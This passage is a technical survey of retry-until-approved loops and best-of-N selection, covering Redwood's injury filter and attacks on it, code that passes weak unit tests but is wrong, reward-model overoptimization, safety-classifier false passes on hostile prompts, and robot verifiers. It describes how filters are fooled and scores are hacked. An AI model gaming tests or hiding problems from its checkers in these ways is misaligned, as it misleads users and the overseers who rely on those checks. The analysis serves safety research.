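Attack times measure how strong the filter is, but they are a poor guide to how often the loop fails. The attackers could write the continuation themselves, but in the loop the policy has to write it. A sentence that the policy almost never writes is unlikely to appear even in a hundred tries. The attacks are more worrying if an attacker can choose a prompt that makes the policy write such sentences often. Ziegler and colleagues did not time attacks in which the attacker could change only the prompt.

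Daniel Ziegler, a member of the team, later wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted on LessWrong as dmz, 2022) that the work fell "well short" of its goal, a system that never produced an injury as far as the team could tell. Random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer. He also wrote that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive.

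Follow-up tests suggest that the filter learned little from the attacks. With a lenient threshold of 50%, it classed more than 99% of held-out passages from the rewriting tool as harmless, although contractors had labelled most passages of this kind as injurious. dmz suspects that much of the apparent gain in robustness came from the filter recognising the style of the attacks. The strict threshold therefore accounts for much of the low miss rate on ordinary stories. Ziegler and colleagues say that other open-ended tasks may not allow such a strict threshold.

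The filter's small size was another limitation. In a comment on the post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 recognised the death in a similar passage when told to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the attackers had built the passage to fool a different model. A fair comparison would measure how long it takes to find new failures in GPT-3.

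### Programs that pass their tests but are wrong

For programs, the filter is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Stroebl and colleagues used two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, and the few tests that come with each task served as the filter. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests for the same tasks. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed all of them, so a false pass was a program that passed the original tests but failed at least one of the added ones.

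They collected at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest. Weaker models wrote fewer correct programs, and a larger share of their *passing* programs was wrong. This relationship was close to linear across several model families.

Each model therefore has an accuracy ceiling. With unlimited retries, the loop eventually returns a passing program for every task the model can pass. Its accuracy is then the share of passing programs that are correct, averaged over tasks. For several weaker models, this ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of retries would let them match it.

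The ceiling depends on the tests as well as the model, and much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. The researchers also left out 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every passing program from every model failed the extended tests. They traced most of these failures to a fault in the extended tests, but if the original tests missed real errors on any of these tasks, leaving them out makes the ceilings look too high.

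The false passes show how a blind spot arises in code. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also cut off the decimals, turning 2.5 into 2, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program sorted number words such as "three" and "one" but lost any that appeared twice. False passes were also worse than correct programs on other measures of quality, such as following requested naming conventions.

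### When another try costs more than it is worth

A faulty program can do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a reward of 1 to a correct program, 0 to no program, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 to a faulty program that passed the tests. For each HumanEval task, they shuffled 200 stored programs 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for each retry limit. They did not subtract anything for computation.

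At a cost of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the main comparison (from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families). At a high enough cost, the best limit was zero, meaning the model was not worth using with those tests at all.

The model of easy and hard tasks from the previous section helps explain this. With the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a program that passes on a later try is less likely to be correct than one that passes early, because most of the easy tasks already have a passing program by then. In the table, the break-even cost is the cost of a false pass at which a try is no longer worth making.

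| Try on which a program first passes | Probability that it is correct | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 84% | 5.1 |
| Second | 58% | 1.4 |
| Third | 42% | 0.7 |
| Tenth or later | 37% | 0.6 |

If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, the system should stop after two tries. If it does four times as much harm, the system should try only once, and at eight times it should not try at all. Below about 0.6 times, the system can retry without limit, because even on hard tasks the benefit from correct programs outweighs the harm from faulty ones.

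The best limit on tries varies considerably between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of false passes rose steeply with extra tries. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models it rose slowly, so their best limits were much higher when false passes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) also shows mathematically that, in systems that rank their candidates, false acceptance on difficult prompts becomes more likely as sampling continues. It proposes adjusting the threshold along the way.

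### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments differ in how often the policy produced good outputs and in how many bad ones the filter let through. The table below separates these effects by applying the previous section's formula to each combination of a policy's rate of bad outputs and a filter's error rates. Each cell gives the share of approved outputs that would be bad. An injury filter cannot check programs, so two of the four cells are hypothetical.

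| Policy and task | Unit tests (pass 25% of bad outputs and all good ones) | Injury filter (passes 0.08% of bad outputs and 75% of good ones) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, 2.4% of outputs bad | 0.6% | 0.003% |
| Hard programming tasks, 87% of outputs bad | 63% | 0.7% |

Swapping the filter changes the odds of a bad output about 230-fold, and swapping the task changes them about 270-fold, so weak tests and the scarcity of good programs contributed about equally to the poor result on code. Retrying with a filter as accurate as Redwood's would be fairly safe even on hard tasks, if the filter stayed that accurate on them.

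By the same accounting, the story task was very favourable to the loop. At 2.2 to 4.9 injuries per 100,000 deliveries, the loop produces at least 20,000 safe sentences for every unsafe one, so on average it is worth using unless an injury is more than 20,000 times as bad as a safe sentence is good. But most of these sentences passed early on easy prompts, and those that pass only after dozens of rejections could be much less reliable.

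Unit tests are like a safety classifier in that both apply a fixed rule that some bad outputs pass every time. With either, retrying increases the share of delivered outputs that come from the prompts or tasks where good outputs are rarest. The accuracy ceiling follows from these features alone, so it applies to safety filters too.

The specific numbers carry over less well to safety filters. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that the tests never reject a correct program, whereas Redwood's filter rejected about a quarter of safe sentences. Each programming task also has its own human-written tests, while a safety classifier applies the same learned weights to every prompt, so it can repeat an error on a topic or writing style across thousands of prompts.

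Good outputs are also scarce for different reasons in code and chat. A weak model fails a hard programming task because it cannot find the solution. A chatbot can nearly always decline a harmful request, even if a manipulative prompt makes it unlikely to do so. But an unsafe reply may do far more harm than a bug, which lowers the best number of tries. The link between weak models and false passes may not hold for safety, because a more capable model could also write harmful text that is harder to recognise.

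### Redrawing against newer safety classifiers

The two most informative recent measurements both use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) drew 256 replies to each of several hundred prompts designed to elicit harmful content. A reply passed the filter if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, gave it a safety score of at least 0.95. They counted a reply as unsafe if a second classifier, from the HarmBench project, labeled it unsafe.

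With a single draw per prompt, 9.1% of the approved replies were unsafe by this standard. That is about 3,000 times the rate for Redwood's stories, although these prompts were hostile and the harms were different. Some of these replies may actually be safe, because any approved reply that the HarmBench classifier labels unsafe counts as a false pass, even if the classifier is wrong.

For 1.6% of the prompts in the same data that had at least one approved reply in 256 draws, every approved reply was unsafe. Retrying cannot help on these prompts, because a loop that returns the first approved reply from the same draws will either deliver an unsafe one or run out of tries. On the other 98.4%, at least one approved reply was safe, but the loop could still reach an unsafe one first.

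*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested resampling while the model was still writing. The system holds back the latest 40 tokens. If a safety classifier flags the reply, the system deletes those tokens and resamples them, up to five times. This causes a short delay, but the user never sees text that the system later replaces.

On BeaverTails, a collection of prompts for testing safety, plain redrawing lowered the share of harmful replies from 12.28% to 10.06%, a reduction of less than one fifth. A version that redrew once and then stopped checking reached 10.72%, so most of the reduction came from the first redraw. Hu and colleagues did not test a system that refuses at the first flag, so their results cannot show how redrawing compares with blocking.

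One likely reason for the small gain is that the system keeps the earlier part of the reply, so if that part has already begun to answer a harmful request, each new draw continues from it. The harmful rate fell to 4.53% when the model first wrote a short criticism of its own text, which then became part of the input. With this method, discarding more text lowered the rate more than adding tries did. Up to 28 tries at redrawing 20 tokens left the rate at about 4.5%, but replacing longer stretches once brought it down to about 1%.

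Some recent designs give the model feedback instead of just drawing again. *RAIL Guard* (2026) tells the model which safety criteria its output failed and why, and contrasts this with blocking and retrying without an explanation. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a medical assistant, sends the model the problems its checkers found and allows up to three revisions. If none passes, it blocks the reply and advises the patient to consult a professional. The formulas for independent draws do not apply to such revisions. Feedback may make a revision more likely to be safe, but it also reveals what the filter rejects, so the model could remove the signs of a problem while leaving the problem in place.

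## Choosing the best-scoring approved candidate

The best-approved rule draws N candidates and delivers the highest-ranked one that passes the filter, rather than the first. LaMDA ranks replies by conversational quality, and several recent robot systems rank candidate movements by expected progress on the task. Ranking often improves the average output. But it also favours unsafe outputs that pass the filter and score well, and a larger N makes the candidates more likely to include one.

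### How ranking changes the odds

Suppose that for some prompt, 39% of draws are safe and approved, 1% are unsafe and approved, and the filter rejects the other 60%. Under the first-pass rule, 2.5% of delivered outputs are unsafe, regardless of the retry limit. Under the best-approved rule, the rate depends on how the unsafe outputs score. The table gives the probability that the system delivers an unsafe output in three cases.

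| Candidates drawn (N) | Unsafe outputs always score highest | Scores are unrelated to safety | Unsafe outputs always score lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 2.5% | practically 0 |
| 500 | 99% | 2.5% | practically 0 |

In the first case, ranking selects an unsafe candidate whenever the filter approves at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. In the last case, it selects an unsafe candidate only when the filter approves at least one unsafe candidate and no safe ones, which has probability 0.61^N − 0.6^N. When scores are unrelated to safety, ranking in effect chooses at random among the approved candidates, so the results match the first-pass rule.

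Like retrying, choosing among N draws can make an event at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw. At N = 10, the bound for unsafe approved outputs is 10%, and the worst case in the table is 9.6%. The first-pass rule also can't multiply the probability of any event by more than 1/Z, which is 2.5 here, but this second limit doesn't apply to the best-approved rule.

The first-pass rule draws again only after a rejection, so it makes few draws on easy prompts, while the best-approved rule draws N candidates on every prompt. With the injury filter's error rates and 2.4% of draws unsafe, the first-pass rule delivers an unsafe output on 0.003% of requests. The best-approved rule with N = 100 would deliver one on 0.2% of requests if unsafe outputs always scored highest.

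Unsafe outputs can score well because ignoring a safety constraint often makes the task easier. A full answer to a dangerous question may look more helpful than a partial one, and a robot arm can reach an object sooner if it passes close to someone's hand. A system could rank by the filter's own safety score instead, which works roughly like a threshold that gets stricter as N grows. This removes unsafe outputs that barely pass the filter, but those that the filter mistakenly gives top safety scores will be selected more often.

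Unsafe outputs can win even when their average score is lower. Wachi and colleagues simulated the 39/1/60 split above, with a true quality of 0.8 for safe approved outputs and 0.2 for unsafe ones. The ranking score was true quality plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs and 1.0 for unsafe ones. Unsafe outputs made up 2.3% of delivered outputs with one draw and 99.96% with 8,192 draws. A batch that large contains about 3,200 safe approved candidates, the best of which typically scores about 1.5, and about 82 unsafe ones, the best of which typically scores about 2.6. The best unsafe candidate typically scores higher because the scores of unsafe outputs vary much more.

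Wachi and colleagues prove that if very high scores are sufficiently more common among unsafe approved outputs than among safe ones, the probability of delivering an unsafe output approaches 1 as N grows. This can happen even if the filter and the ranking score both have tiny average errors. For example, if unsafe approved outputs make up one draw in 10,000 and always score highest, about 30,000 draws give a 95% chance of delivering one.

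### Over-optimising an imperfect score

Researchers first studied this problem without a safety filter, using *best-of-N*, which draws N outputs and delivers the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, which is trained on comparisons between outputs to predict which ones people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a fixed reward model, whose score they called the gold reward. They used its scores to label comparisons, trained proxy reward models on those labels, and selected outputs by proxy score. As N increased, the gold reward of the selected outputs first rose and then fell.

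For best-of-N, they fitted the gold reward with the curve

R(d) = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the policy's ordinary ones. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The standard formula for the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.4 at N = 10 and 3.6 at N = 100. Each doubling of N therefore adds less than 0.7, and a system may need many more draws to go from the peak to a clear decline.

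*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem with picking the highest-scoring candidate to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value and therefore pays too much. Similarly, a candidate can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrated it, and a larger batch gives overrated candidates more chances to come first.

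*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which best-of-N falls short of a good policy by at least about 0.17 × √N × ε, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error. The case relies on an answer with a probability of at least 3/N, which has a better than 95% chance of appearing among N draws. If its probability is exactly 3/N, the answer is rare enough that the reward model can overrate it by ε × √(N/3) without its root-mean-square error exceeding ε. This worst case rules out a guarantee based on average error alone, but it does not predict what a typical reward model will do.

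Khalaf and colleagues allow for four patterns as N grows: true quality can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. They state as a theorem that any bounded measure of true quality has at most one turning point, but this is too broad. Suppose outputs are good if their score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then delivers a good output 40% of the time at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 7% at N = 30 and 63% at N = 1,000, so true quality has at least two turning points.

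The conclusion does hold if true quality rises to a single peak and then falls as the score increases. This condition matters for HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best N from outputs that have both proxy and true scores. If the highest scores behave differently from those just below them, a test at small N may give no information about larger N.

The turning point also depends on how much data trained the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling on the achievable gain that grows with the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence. Since K is close to log N − 1 for large N, the number of useful draws can grow at most roughly in proportion to M. According to the formula, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000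 comparisons, raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxies and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and the square root of M explained 80.3%. The first two fits are so close that the exact form is uncertain. The gold model measured general preference, so these figures do not show how much data a safety filter needs.

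### Ranking chatbot replies that have passed a filter

Wachi and colleagues also applied the best-approved rule to the filtered replies to hostile prompts described in the previous section. They ranked the approved replies with one of two reward models and judged safety with the same classifier as before.

With Beaver, a reward model from Peking University, the share of unsafe replies rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With Skywork-Reward-V2, it fell to 6.8%. Both runs used the same candidates, filter decisions and safety labels, so the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the candidates.

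An unsafe reply can be selected either because no approved candidate is safe or because it outscores the safe ones. The first cause accounted for 1.6 percentage points at N = 256 with either reward model. The second accounted for 11.7 points with Beaver and 5.3 with Skywork. Beaver's figure is likely higher in part because its developers trained it to rate helpfulness separately from harm, so its score may not penalise a helpful answer to a harmful request.

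These effects are far below the theoretical worst case. With Beaver, the rate of unsafe replies rose by less than half while the number of draws rose 256-fold. But the extra selection was of little use, because Beaver's scores for the delivered replies rose with N while their ratings from GPT-5 mini, which penalised unsafe and unresponsive replies, got worse. The rate of unsafe replies fell with Skywork, but larger batches might still be less safe, because rare high-scoring failures may not appear in 256 draws.

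### A robot with a faulty simulator

A robot applies the selection rule many times per task, and a score for progress can conflict directly with safety. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation. The policy was π0.5, a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It attempted 60 cases from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which a robot arm must handle objects correctly while avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands.

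At each decision, the policy proposed N short sequences of movements, with N between 1 and 75. The verifier was a physics simulator that predicted the next five control steps for each candidate. It averaged two scores, one for safety, which fell with each predicted violation, and one for progress on the task. The robot executed the candidate with the highest average. This differs from the best-approved rule because a candidate with a predicted violation can still be chosen if it makes enough progress.

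The researchers then introduced errors into the verifier while leaving the robot's actual environment unchanged. One version added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. A perfect verifier used the same scoring rule with accurate physics. Each setting covered 600 episodes, ten for each case. *Safe completion* means the robot finished the task without a violation.

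| Setting | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| 75 candidates, noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| 75 candidates, arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| 75 candidates, arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| 75 candidates, average of the three faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |

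On average, selection with a faulty verifier was somewhat better than no selection. It kept about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion (3.2 of 6.0 points) but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations (1.2 of 5.8 points). If the episodes are independent, the 1.2-point reduction could be due to chance, but the perfect verifier's 5.8-point reduction is too large for that.

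Results on some groups of tasks got worse with larger N. On the hardest tasks involving human hands, when the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the robot had to place a banana and the simulated arm responded too weakly, violations rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50, although the robot completed the task every time. In a task with a frying pan and noisy positions, the predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 at N = 5 to 0.196 at N = 75, while their accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

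Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and each single-task figure comes from only ten episodes, so the banana result is a change from four violations to eight. The evidence for the human hands result is stronger. With 18 repetitions per case instead of ten, safe completion fell from 77% to 64% and violations rose from 13% to 20%. However, the predicted score of the selected actions also fell in that group, so it isn't a clear case of behaviour getting worse while the score rises.

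### Unsafe actions that the verifier accepted or missed

The verifier can select an unsafe action in two ways. It may predict a violation but select the action anyway because the progress score outweighs the penalty, which Khattar and colleagues call an *accepted unsafe choice*. Even a verifier that predicts perfectly can do this, because the choice depends on how safety and progress are weighted. In a *missed unsafe choice*, the verifier wrongly predicts no violation, so the action is a false pass.

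Khattar and colleagues tested a *safety-first* rule, which is the best-approved rule. It discards every candidate with a predicted violation and selects the remaining candidate with the most progress. They applied it to decisions saved from runs with noisy positions and 75 candidates per decision, on the 40 cases at the two easier levels. To compare values of N in identical situations, they limited the rule to the first N candidates at each decision. The number of decisions with a missed unsafe action rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

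Both figures are small relative to the total number of decisions. The full set of 60 cases produced about 20,000 decisions, so these 40 probably produced roughly 13,000. That would mean the rate rose from about 0.7% to 1.2%. But a robot makes dozens of decisions in an episode, and one unsafe action is enough to cause a violation.

Part of the rise may come from a change in which decisions the researchers counted. When the verifier predicted a violation for every candidate, the safety-first rule selected nothing and the researchers excluded the decision. This happened 268 times at N = 5, 68 times at N = 10, 3 times at N = 30 and never at N = 50 or 75. The count at N = 75 therefore includes 268 decisions that are missing at N = 5, in which the verifier predicted violations for all of the first five candidates. If a quarter of these ended in a missed unsafe action, they would explain the entire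 rise of 66. If they ended that way no more often than the other decisions, they would explain about two of the 66. The published totals don't show which is closer, but a count restricted to decisions with an approved candidate at N = 5 would.

The exclusions also matter for a working robot, which would have used its fallback on those 268 decisions with N = 5. With N = 75, it acts on all of them, including any where the only approved candidates are false passes.

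Exclusions can't explain the increase under the other two errors. For these errors, Khattar and colleagues counted missed choices under the original averaging rule, which always selects an action, and the number of decisions varied by less than 1%. As N grew, missed choices rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. These counts come from separate runs at each N, so the robot may have reached different situations. Still, because missed choices increased under all three errors, ranking itself probably contributes.

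The remedy depends on the type of error. If the noise in the predicted positions is independent in each simulation, simulating the winning candidate again would catch some of the missed violations. But if the simulated arm always responds too strongly, repeating the simulation would give the same wrong prediction, so the robot would need a different verifier.

### Learned verifiers for robots

As N grows, some learned verifiers keep selecting better actions after others have started selecting worse ones. Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) compared two verifiers in *RoboMonkey*, using 1,000 situations from recorded demonstrations. The policy, OpenVLA, proposed up to 64 actions for each situation, and the researchers measured how far the selected action was from the demonstrator's.

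One verifier was the value function from V-GPS, an earlier system that learned from recorded data which actions lead to good outcomes. Its choices got worse with more than 8 candidates, and it reduced the error by 6% compared with OpenVLA's default action. RoboMonkey's verifier kept improving up to 64 candidates and reduced the error by 21%.

This test favours RoboMonkey, because its verifier learned from 20 million comparisons labelled with the same distance measure. But RoboMonkey also did better than V-GPS on a physical robot. Over 40 trials per method, OpenVLA succeeded 35% of the time on its own, 30% with V-GPS and 60% with RoboMonkey.

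A verifier can also fail when the policy changes. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired RoboMonkey's verifier with another policy, π0. When instructions were worded unusually, average success on four familiar tasks fell from 41.5% for π0 alone to 7.5% with the verifier. The researchers say this is likely because the verifier had learned from OpenVLA's actions, which differ from π0's, and because it judged single steps, whereas π0 plans several steps together.

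Their own verifier, CoVer, raised success on these tasks to 57%, partly by choosing among rephrased instructions as well as actions. In a separate test of action selection, its error fell from 0.166 with one candidate to 0.155 with two, 0.149 with four and 0.147 with 16. Four candidates gave almost nine tenths of the total improvement, so a small N would have given most of the benefit with much less risk of choosing an overrated action.

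*DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast on a set of long tasks. It trains a verifier with extra weight on moments when the policy's proposals differ most, such as just before a grasp. With this verifier, π0's success rate rose steadily, from 83.5% without selection to 84.0% with 4 candidates and 89.3% with 32. A rival method, which picks the action most similar to the other candidates, reached 84.5% with 8 candidates but fell to 82.3% with 32.

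A general-purpose model may not be good enough as a verifier. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on simulated household agents that choose steps such as picking up an apple or opening a fridge. An off-the-shelf multimodal language model gave no improvement, but after one was trained on invented examples of mistakes, success rose from 65% to 71% on one benchmark and from 44% to 49% on another.

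These four projects show that sampling more candidates does not necessarily make the chosen action worse. However, none of them counted safety violations separately from failed tasks, and a verifier that gets steadily better at picking successful actions could still favour an unsafe shortcut.

### Softer selection

One remedy is *soft best-of-N*, which chooses candidate i with a probability proportional to exp(β × score of i) instead of always taking the top score. The parameter β controls how strongly the score affects the choice. At β = 0, the choice is uniformly random. If the system applies this only to approved candidates, β = 0 gives the same output distribution as the first-pass rule, and a very large β gives the best-approved rule.

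Khattar and colleagues tried four values of β on all 60 robot cases with N = 75. For each verifier error, the table compares the best of these values with always choosing the highest-scoring candidate.

| Verifier error | Safe completion, highest score | Safe completion, soft | Violations, highest score | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
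| Arm responds too strongly (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy positions (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The improvements are consistent but uncertain. With 600 episodes per setting, they are roughly 1.4 to 1.8 standard errors in the first two rows and one or less in the third. The researchers also chose the best of several values of β using the same cases reported in the table, which exaggerates the benefit. At β = 0.5, selection was so close to random that most of the gain over the unaided policy disappeared.

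In two of the three conditions, soft selection with a faulty verifier achieved a higher safe completion rate than top-score selection with the perfect verifier (49.8%). The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, soft selection must do more than protect against prediction errors, because the perfect verifier makes none. The verifier looks only five steps ahead, so the action with the best immediate score may be a poor choice for the whole task, and some randomness could help. Testing soft selection with the perfect verifier would separate this effect from protection against prediction errors.

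### Recalibrated weights

Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the weights on safety and progress. For each type of error, they fitted weights that maximised the accurate score of the selected actions on saved decisions. They then used these weights with soft selection at β = 16 and N = 75.

On the hardest tasks with human hands and an arm that responded too strongly, the robot using the fitted weights completed 43 of 50 episodes safely and had violations in 2, compared with 34 and 6 for soft selection with the original weights. The researchers had picked out this group of tasks, among others, because results were poor with large N.

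The benefit did not extend to the full benchmark. On the 57 cases that the researchers had not used for fitting, the same error produced a smaller change: safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%, and violations fell from 5.4% to 4.4%. When the arm responded too weakly, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. The weights for these two errors came from 90 decisions in three cases, which may be too few to represent the other 57.

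When positions were noisy, the fitting procedure set the weight on safety to zero. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. The procedure maximised an average of safety and progress, so it could ignore an unreliable safety prediction to gain more progress. A developer who recalibrates this way needs a separate limit on violations, because the procedure may otherwise remove the safety score.

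### A limit that does not depend on N

Wachi and colleagues give a guarantee for softer selection. Let κ be the share of approved outputs that are unsafe, which is also the first-pass rule's rate of unsafe deliveries. Let C measure how far the final choice concentrates on some approved outputs at the expense of others, with C = 1 for a random choice among them. Then

|P(delivered output is unsafe) − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

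In the example at the start of this section, κ is 2.5%. A selection rule with C = 1.1 delivers an unsafe output at most 7.4% of the time, and one with C = 2 at most 18%, however many candidates the system draws. At C = 1 the rate is exactly κ, so the guarantee limits how much ranking can amplify the filter's mistakes but does not correct them.

The researchers tested a rule that keeps C below a chosen limit on the chatbot replies. With Beaver, the rule's unsafe rate was closer to that of randomly chosen approved replies than the best-approved rule's was. With Skywork at N = 256, 8.7% of the rule's replies were unsafe, compared with 6.8% when taking the top score. Skywork's ranking already favoured safe replies, so weakening it discarded useful information. A developer can find out which situation applies by labelling the replies that win at the intended N and comparing their failure rate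 with that of randomly chosen approved replies.

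## Resampling a robot's actions at every step

A robot that resamples its actions runs the loop hundreds of times per task, and an action may cause harm long after the filter has approved it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down well before the edge. Suppose the car's speed is the number of cells it moves per step, and braking lowers it by one each step. From speed 3, a braking car covers 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 more cells before it stops. An action that leaves it at speed 3 with two cells of road ahead is therefore unsafe, even though the car is still on the road.

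The filter has to predict where an action leads, which depends partly on what the robot does afterwards. Some safety critics estimate the risk of failure if the robot keeps following its current policy, while others estimate whether a well-chosen sequence of later actions could still avoid failure. In this section, a false pass is an approved action that makes failure unavoidable or more likely than the designer allows.

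### How errors add up over an episode

Let p be the probability that the action the robot executes at a given step is a false pass. If p is the same at every step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in T steps is

1 − (1 − p)^T

| False passes per executed action (p) | 30 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
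| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

To keep the chance below 1% over 500 steps, p has to be below about 1 in 50,000.

Blocking and redrawing differ far more in risk over an episode than at a single step. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps, and in every state 10% of a controller's proposals are unsafe. The filter approves 1% of the unsafe proposals and rejects 20% of the safe ones. A robot that halts at the first rejection executes two or three actions on average and has a 0.4% chance of executing an unsafe one before it stops. A robot that redraws until the filter approves an action completes all 500 steps, with a 50% chance of executing at least one unsafe action. At any one step, redrawing raises the risk only from 0.10% to 0.14%. Most of the difference over the episode comes from the robot continuing to act, which it must do to finish its task.

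The steps are rarely independent. If the filter has a blind spot, false passes cluster in the situations it affects. Suppose a household robot's filter fails only around glass tables, which one home in fifty contains, and 5% of the actions executed in those homes are false passes. The average p is still 0.1%. But practically every 500-step episode in those homes contains a false pass, so only 2% of all episodes do, compared with 39% if the steps were independent.

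Independence also fails because each action determines the next state. A series of approved but slightly risky actions can bring a walking robot into an awkward posture, where more of the proposed actions are unsafe and the critic had less training data. The probability p therefore rises during the episode, and a developer who measured it in ordinary postures would underestimate the danger.

The chance of at least one false pass is at most the sum of the probabilities at the individual steps, however the errors depend on each other. For p = 0.1% and 500 steps, this limit is 50%. The developer still has to measure those probabilities in the states that the filtered robot reaches. Not every false pass ends in an accident, because a later action may correct it.

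### SQRL: masking the actions a critic rejects

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), which trains a robot in two phases. The robot first learns an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator, and SQRL uses those failures to train a safety critic. The robot then learns the more dangerous target task while the critic filters its actions.

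The critic needs only a signal that a failure has happened, such as a fall. It scores a failed state as 1. In any other state s, it learns to make the score of action a match

Q(s, a) = γ × average of Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Each training update passes the warning one step further back, from the fall to the stumble before it and then to the step that caused the stumble.

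During the target task, the program samples k actions and discards those whose risk, as estimated by the critic, is above a threshold. It then draws one of the rest at random, giving more weight to actions with a higher probability under the policy. The k actions already come from the policy, so an unweighted draw would be equivalent to taking the first action that passes. The extra weighting favours the policy's typical actions, for which the critic probably has more data. The critic's score plays no part in this last draw, so the draw does not favour actions whose risk the critic has underestimated.

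In the practice phase, by contrast, the program chooses the riskiest actions that still pass, those just below the threshold. Executing them tests whether the critic's boundary is in the right place. This is useful when failures do little harm, but it would be a poor rule for a deployed robot.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filtered policy keeps its discounted probability of failure below the threshold, under four assumptions:

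- The critic's estimates are exactly right.
- Any action that can lead straight to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The practice data cover every state and action that the robot meets later.
- Every safe state offers at least one safe action.

They say they make these assumptions only for the analysis. The first rules out false passes. The second excludes small risks, such as a 1% chance of slipping at each step, which would make a fall almost certain over 500 steps.

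Discounting also weakens the filter. Most of the experiments used a discount factor γ of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. A failure that is certain to happen seven steps later scores 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08, so even a perfect critic would approve the action. The robot can still escape if six steps are enough to avoid the failure, but a car that needs ten steps to stop would go over the cliff.

The experiments used three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer path around them, and with SQRL it fell about 1% of the time while learning. In the second, Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, learned to run faster than it had during practice. With SQRL it fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as with the same learning method without a critic. In the third, a robot hand had to rotate a cube. The hand dropped the cube less often with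 SQRL than with any other method, although it performed the task better with the version without a critic.

A Minitaur episode lasts 500 steps. If the 5% refers to episodes, the robot fell about once every 10,000 steps, so even a low failure rate per step led to a fall in one of every 20 episodes. The threshold gave some control over this kind of risk. In the lava task, the agent walked around the pits at a threshold of 0.05 and took the bridge at 0.2.

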